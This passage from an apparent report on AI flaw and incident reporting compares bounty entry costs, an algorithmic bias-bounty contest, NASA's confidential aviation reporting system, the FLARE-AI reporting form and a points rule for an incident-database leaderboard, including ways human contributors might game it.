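The threshold exists in this example only if the company keeps its bounty fixed. A company that adjusts its bounty never gains from the entry cost, because it could discourage reports by paying less. That reasoning seems too simple for 2026, when curl's experience suggested that report volume can stay high without any bounty.

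A platform could also misjudge its own rule. In the model, having fewer rivals raises each remaining expert's chance of being first to a severe bug from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. The platform would see individual researchers succeeding more often, even though the group as a whole was protecting the company less.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a cautious test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has helped if it saves more on triage and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a rule saves $60,000 and the company receives three fewer of these reports, the rule passes as long as a breach costs less than $20,000. If a breach costs more, the rule may still have helped, because attackers won't exploit every unreported bug.

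The model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out low-quality reports. All of its triage work comes from experts searching for real bugs, although platforms introduced these rules to stop spam. The model therefore omits the rules' main benefit, and a company that receives many low-quality reports might gain from an entry cost even when the model predicts a loss. The threshold of 0.21 also doesn't translate directly into dollars or hours, because it is based on illustrative numbers. If attackers and researchers mostly look for different bugs, as some evidence suggests, losing a few researchers does less harm than the model implies.

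Still, the model is a good argument against rules that burden all reporters equally. A filter that removed only bad reports would save the same amount of triage work without losing experts. Cantina's refundable deposit is closer to such a filter than the Ethereum Foundation's fee, provided reviewers rarely keep a deposit by mistake.

### Letting a test decide

For some AI flaws, a test can replace most of the reviewing. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a contest in which each entry includes a rule that picks out a group of cases on which the existing model does badly, and a new model that does better on that group.

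The organiser tests the pair on data the entrants have never seen. If the new model makes fewer errors on the group, the organiser accepts the entry and uses the new model for those cases. Because entrants must supply a better model, each accepted entry shows that improvement is possible. A face-recognition system may do badly on photos of covered faces, for example, but perhaps no model could do better. The organiser also has to guard against luck, because someone who tries thousands of pairs will eventually find one that happens to fit the hidden data.

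Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying entrants in proportion to the size of the group they identify times the reduction in its error rate. Suppose a model makes errors in 20 percent of cases, and an entrant finds a group that contains a tenth of the cases and whose error rate can fall from 30 to 20 percent. The overall error rate then falls by one percentage point, to 19 percent. If the organiser pays $1,000 per point, the entrant earns $1,000, and total payments can never exceed $20,000 because the error rate can't fall below zero.

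This payment rule also removes some of the usual ways to cheat. Reporting the group as two halves earns $500 twice, no more than reporting it whole. A duplicate report earns nothing because the organiser has already updated the model, so the report can't improve it further. Twitter's bias bounty, by contrast, relied on human judges.

But the test can measure errors only when somebody has recorded the right answer. It can show that a model misreads one group's handwriting more often, because the correct text is known. There is no such record for whether a chatbot has made a child dependent on it, or whether an employer should score job applicants' faces at all. If the recorded answers come from past discrimination, a model that repeats it will look accurate. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't reveal bias against people missing from the data.

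Small groups are also at a disadvantage, because improvements for them earn smaller payments and there are fewer cases to confirm them. The Algorithmic Justice League raised a similar objection to Twitter's rubric. Entrants also have to build a model, so a person who has experienced the bias may need a programmer's help to report it.

### Protection instead of prizes

Aviation gives people a reason to report failures without ranking or paying them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes the details that would identify the senders.

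In return, reporters get limited protection. If the FAA finds that a reporter broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence, as long as they filed within ten days, the violation was accidental, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and the FAA can still record the violation. NASA uses the reports to issue safety alerts, a monthly newsletter and a public database. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and more than two million to date.

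The protection gives people no reason to split one event into five to climb a ranking, but it biases which events they report. They have the strongest incentive to report events that could get them into trouble, so the number of reports can't show how often each kind of mistake occurs.

McGregor argues that AI needs the same blameless culture, in which the first occurrence of a failure is a chance to learn, not a reason to punish someone. Pilots fear penalties from the FAA, which can promise to waive them. The main obstacle for AI is that companies fear lawsuits from people they have harmed, and no regulator can waive those people's claims without a change in the law. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting.

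A legislature could bar safety reports as evidence while letting victims prove their case in other ways. This might persuade some companies to report, but it could also make valid claims harder to win, because victims often have little access to the facts. Protecting individual employees who report would raise fewer objections.

McGregor recommends starting smaller. Companies could record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements. Governments could begin by collecting AI security incidents, which are less contentious because security reporting is already well established. Internal records might make products safer, but the public record would be as incomplete as before.

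### A shorter form

Making good reports easier to write also helps. *FLARE-AI* describes an open-source reporting form, developed after a survey of 12 reporting systems and consultations with 49 experts. One system's form had 53 fields, while another's had 7. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only 6 fields are required, although a thorough reporter may see up to 30.

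After filling in the form, the reporter can download the report or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. Today, someone who finds a flaw that affects five companies' models may have to fill in five forms. The single form also collects details that developers need but often don't get, such as the model version and whether the reporter used a website or another company's product.

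In the threshold model, an easier form reduces the effort of filing weak reports as well as good ones. Sending one report to many places could also multiply the triage work if each recipient checks it separately. *FLARE-AI* leaves the effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. The clearest gain is for people who have a valid report but don't know where to send it, which is a problem prizes wouldn't solve.

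### A scoring rule for an incident leaderboard

An organiser who wants to keep a leaderboard could at least change what it counts. Suppose an incident database gives credit only after an editor accepts a submission, deducts a point for each rejection, and gives extra credit for harms it has declared under-covered. Those might be failures of benefits or hiring software, or incidents in countries with few records. The table shows scores for two invented contributors. One submits 60 articles from the main technology news sites, and the other submits 10 from local newspapers and court records.

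| Result of a submission | Points | News-site contributor | Local contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New incident | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| New incident of an under-covered kind | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| New facts about a recorded incident | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat with nothing new | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected | −1 | 24 | 2 |
| **Ranking by number of new incidents** | | **24** | **7** |
| **Ranking by points** | | **24** | **33** |

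The news-site contributor wins easily by count, but the local contributor wins by points and takes up a sixth as much of the editors' time, if every submission takes equally long to review. The points result depends on the weights, because the local contributor would lose 23 to 24 if under-covered incidents earned 4 points instead of 6. An organiser should therefore decide in advance how many ordinary incidents it would give up for one under-covered incident, and publish that number.

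The rule also changes which submissions are worth sending. Ignoring the time spent on submissions, a report of an ordinary incident needs at least a one-in-three chance of acceptance to gain points on average, while a report of an under-covered incident needs only a one-in-seven chance. This encourages people to submit less certain reports of the failures the database is most likely to miss.

The deduction conflicts with the AIID's advice to submit an event when unsure. To avoid discouraging beginners, the organiser could exempt each person's first four submissions from deductions, much as GitHub gives newcomers four attempts. It could also spare honest mistakes, as Cantina does, and deduct points only when the submitter ignored an obvious problem, such as a source that never mentions AI.

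People could still game the rule in several ways:

- **Splitting events.** A faulty benefits system that harms five families would earn 6 points as one incident and 30 as five. The extra credit makes splitting more tempting, so editors would have to decide what counts as one event before awarding points.
- **Relabelling.** Someone could submit a foreign newspaper's story about an American deepfake and claim credit for an under-covered country. Editors should assign the category themselves, based on where the harm happened.
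- **Using a second account.** A contributor could send doubtful reports anonymously and strong ones under their own name. If the database removed anonymous reports from the ranking, it could still accept them, but it could not penalise whoever sent the bad ones.
- **Inventing obscure incidents.** The rule pays the most for cases that editors find hardest to verify. The database could hold back the extra 4 points until a second independent source appears, although some real incidents will never have one.
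- **Reviewing rivals.** O'Hare and Shepherd propose having other hackers verify bug reports, and warn that a verifier could dismiss a report and then submit the same bug. An incident editor who competes on the leaderboard has the same opportunity, so editors should not be in the ranking.

The organiser would also have to revise the list of under-covered harms, as eBird's Avicaching revised its points for places. If many people start submitting hiring failures, those will no longer need extra credit. Frequent changes make the rule harder to exploit, but also make long investigations harder for volunteers to plan. One solution is to guarantee the current points for several months to anyone who registers a topic before starting work on it.
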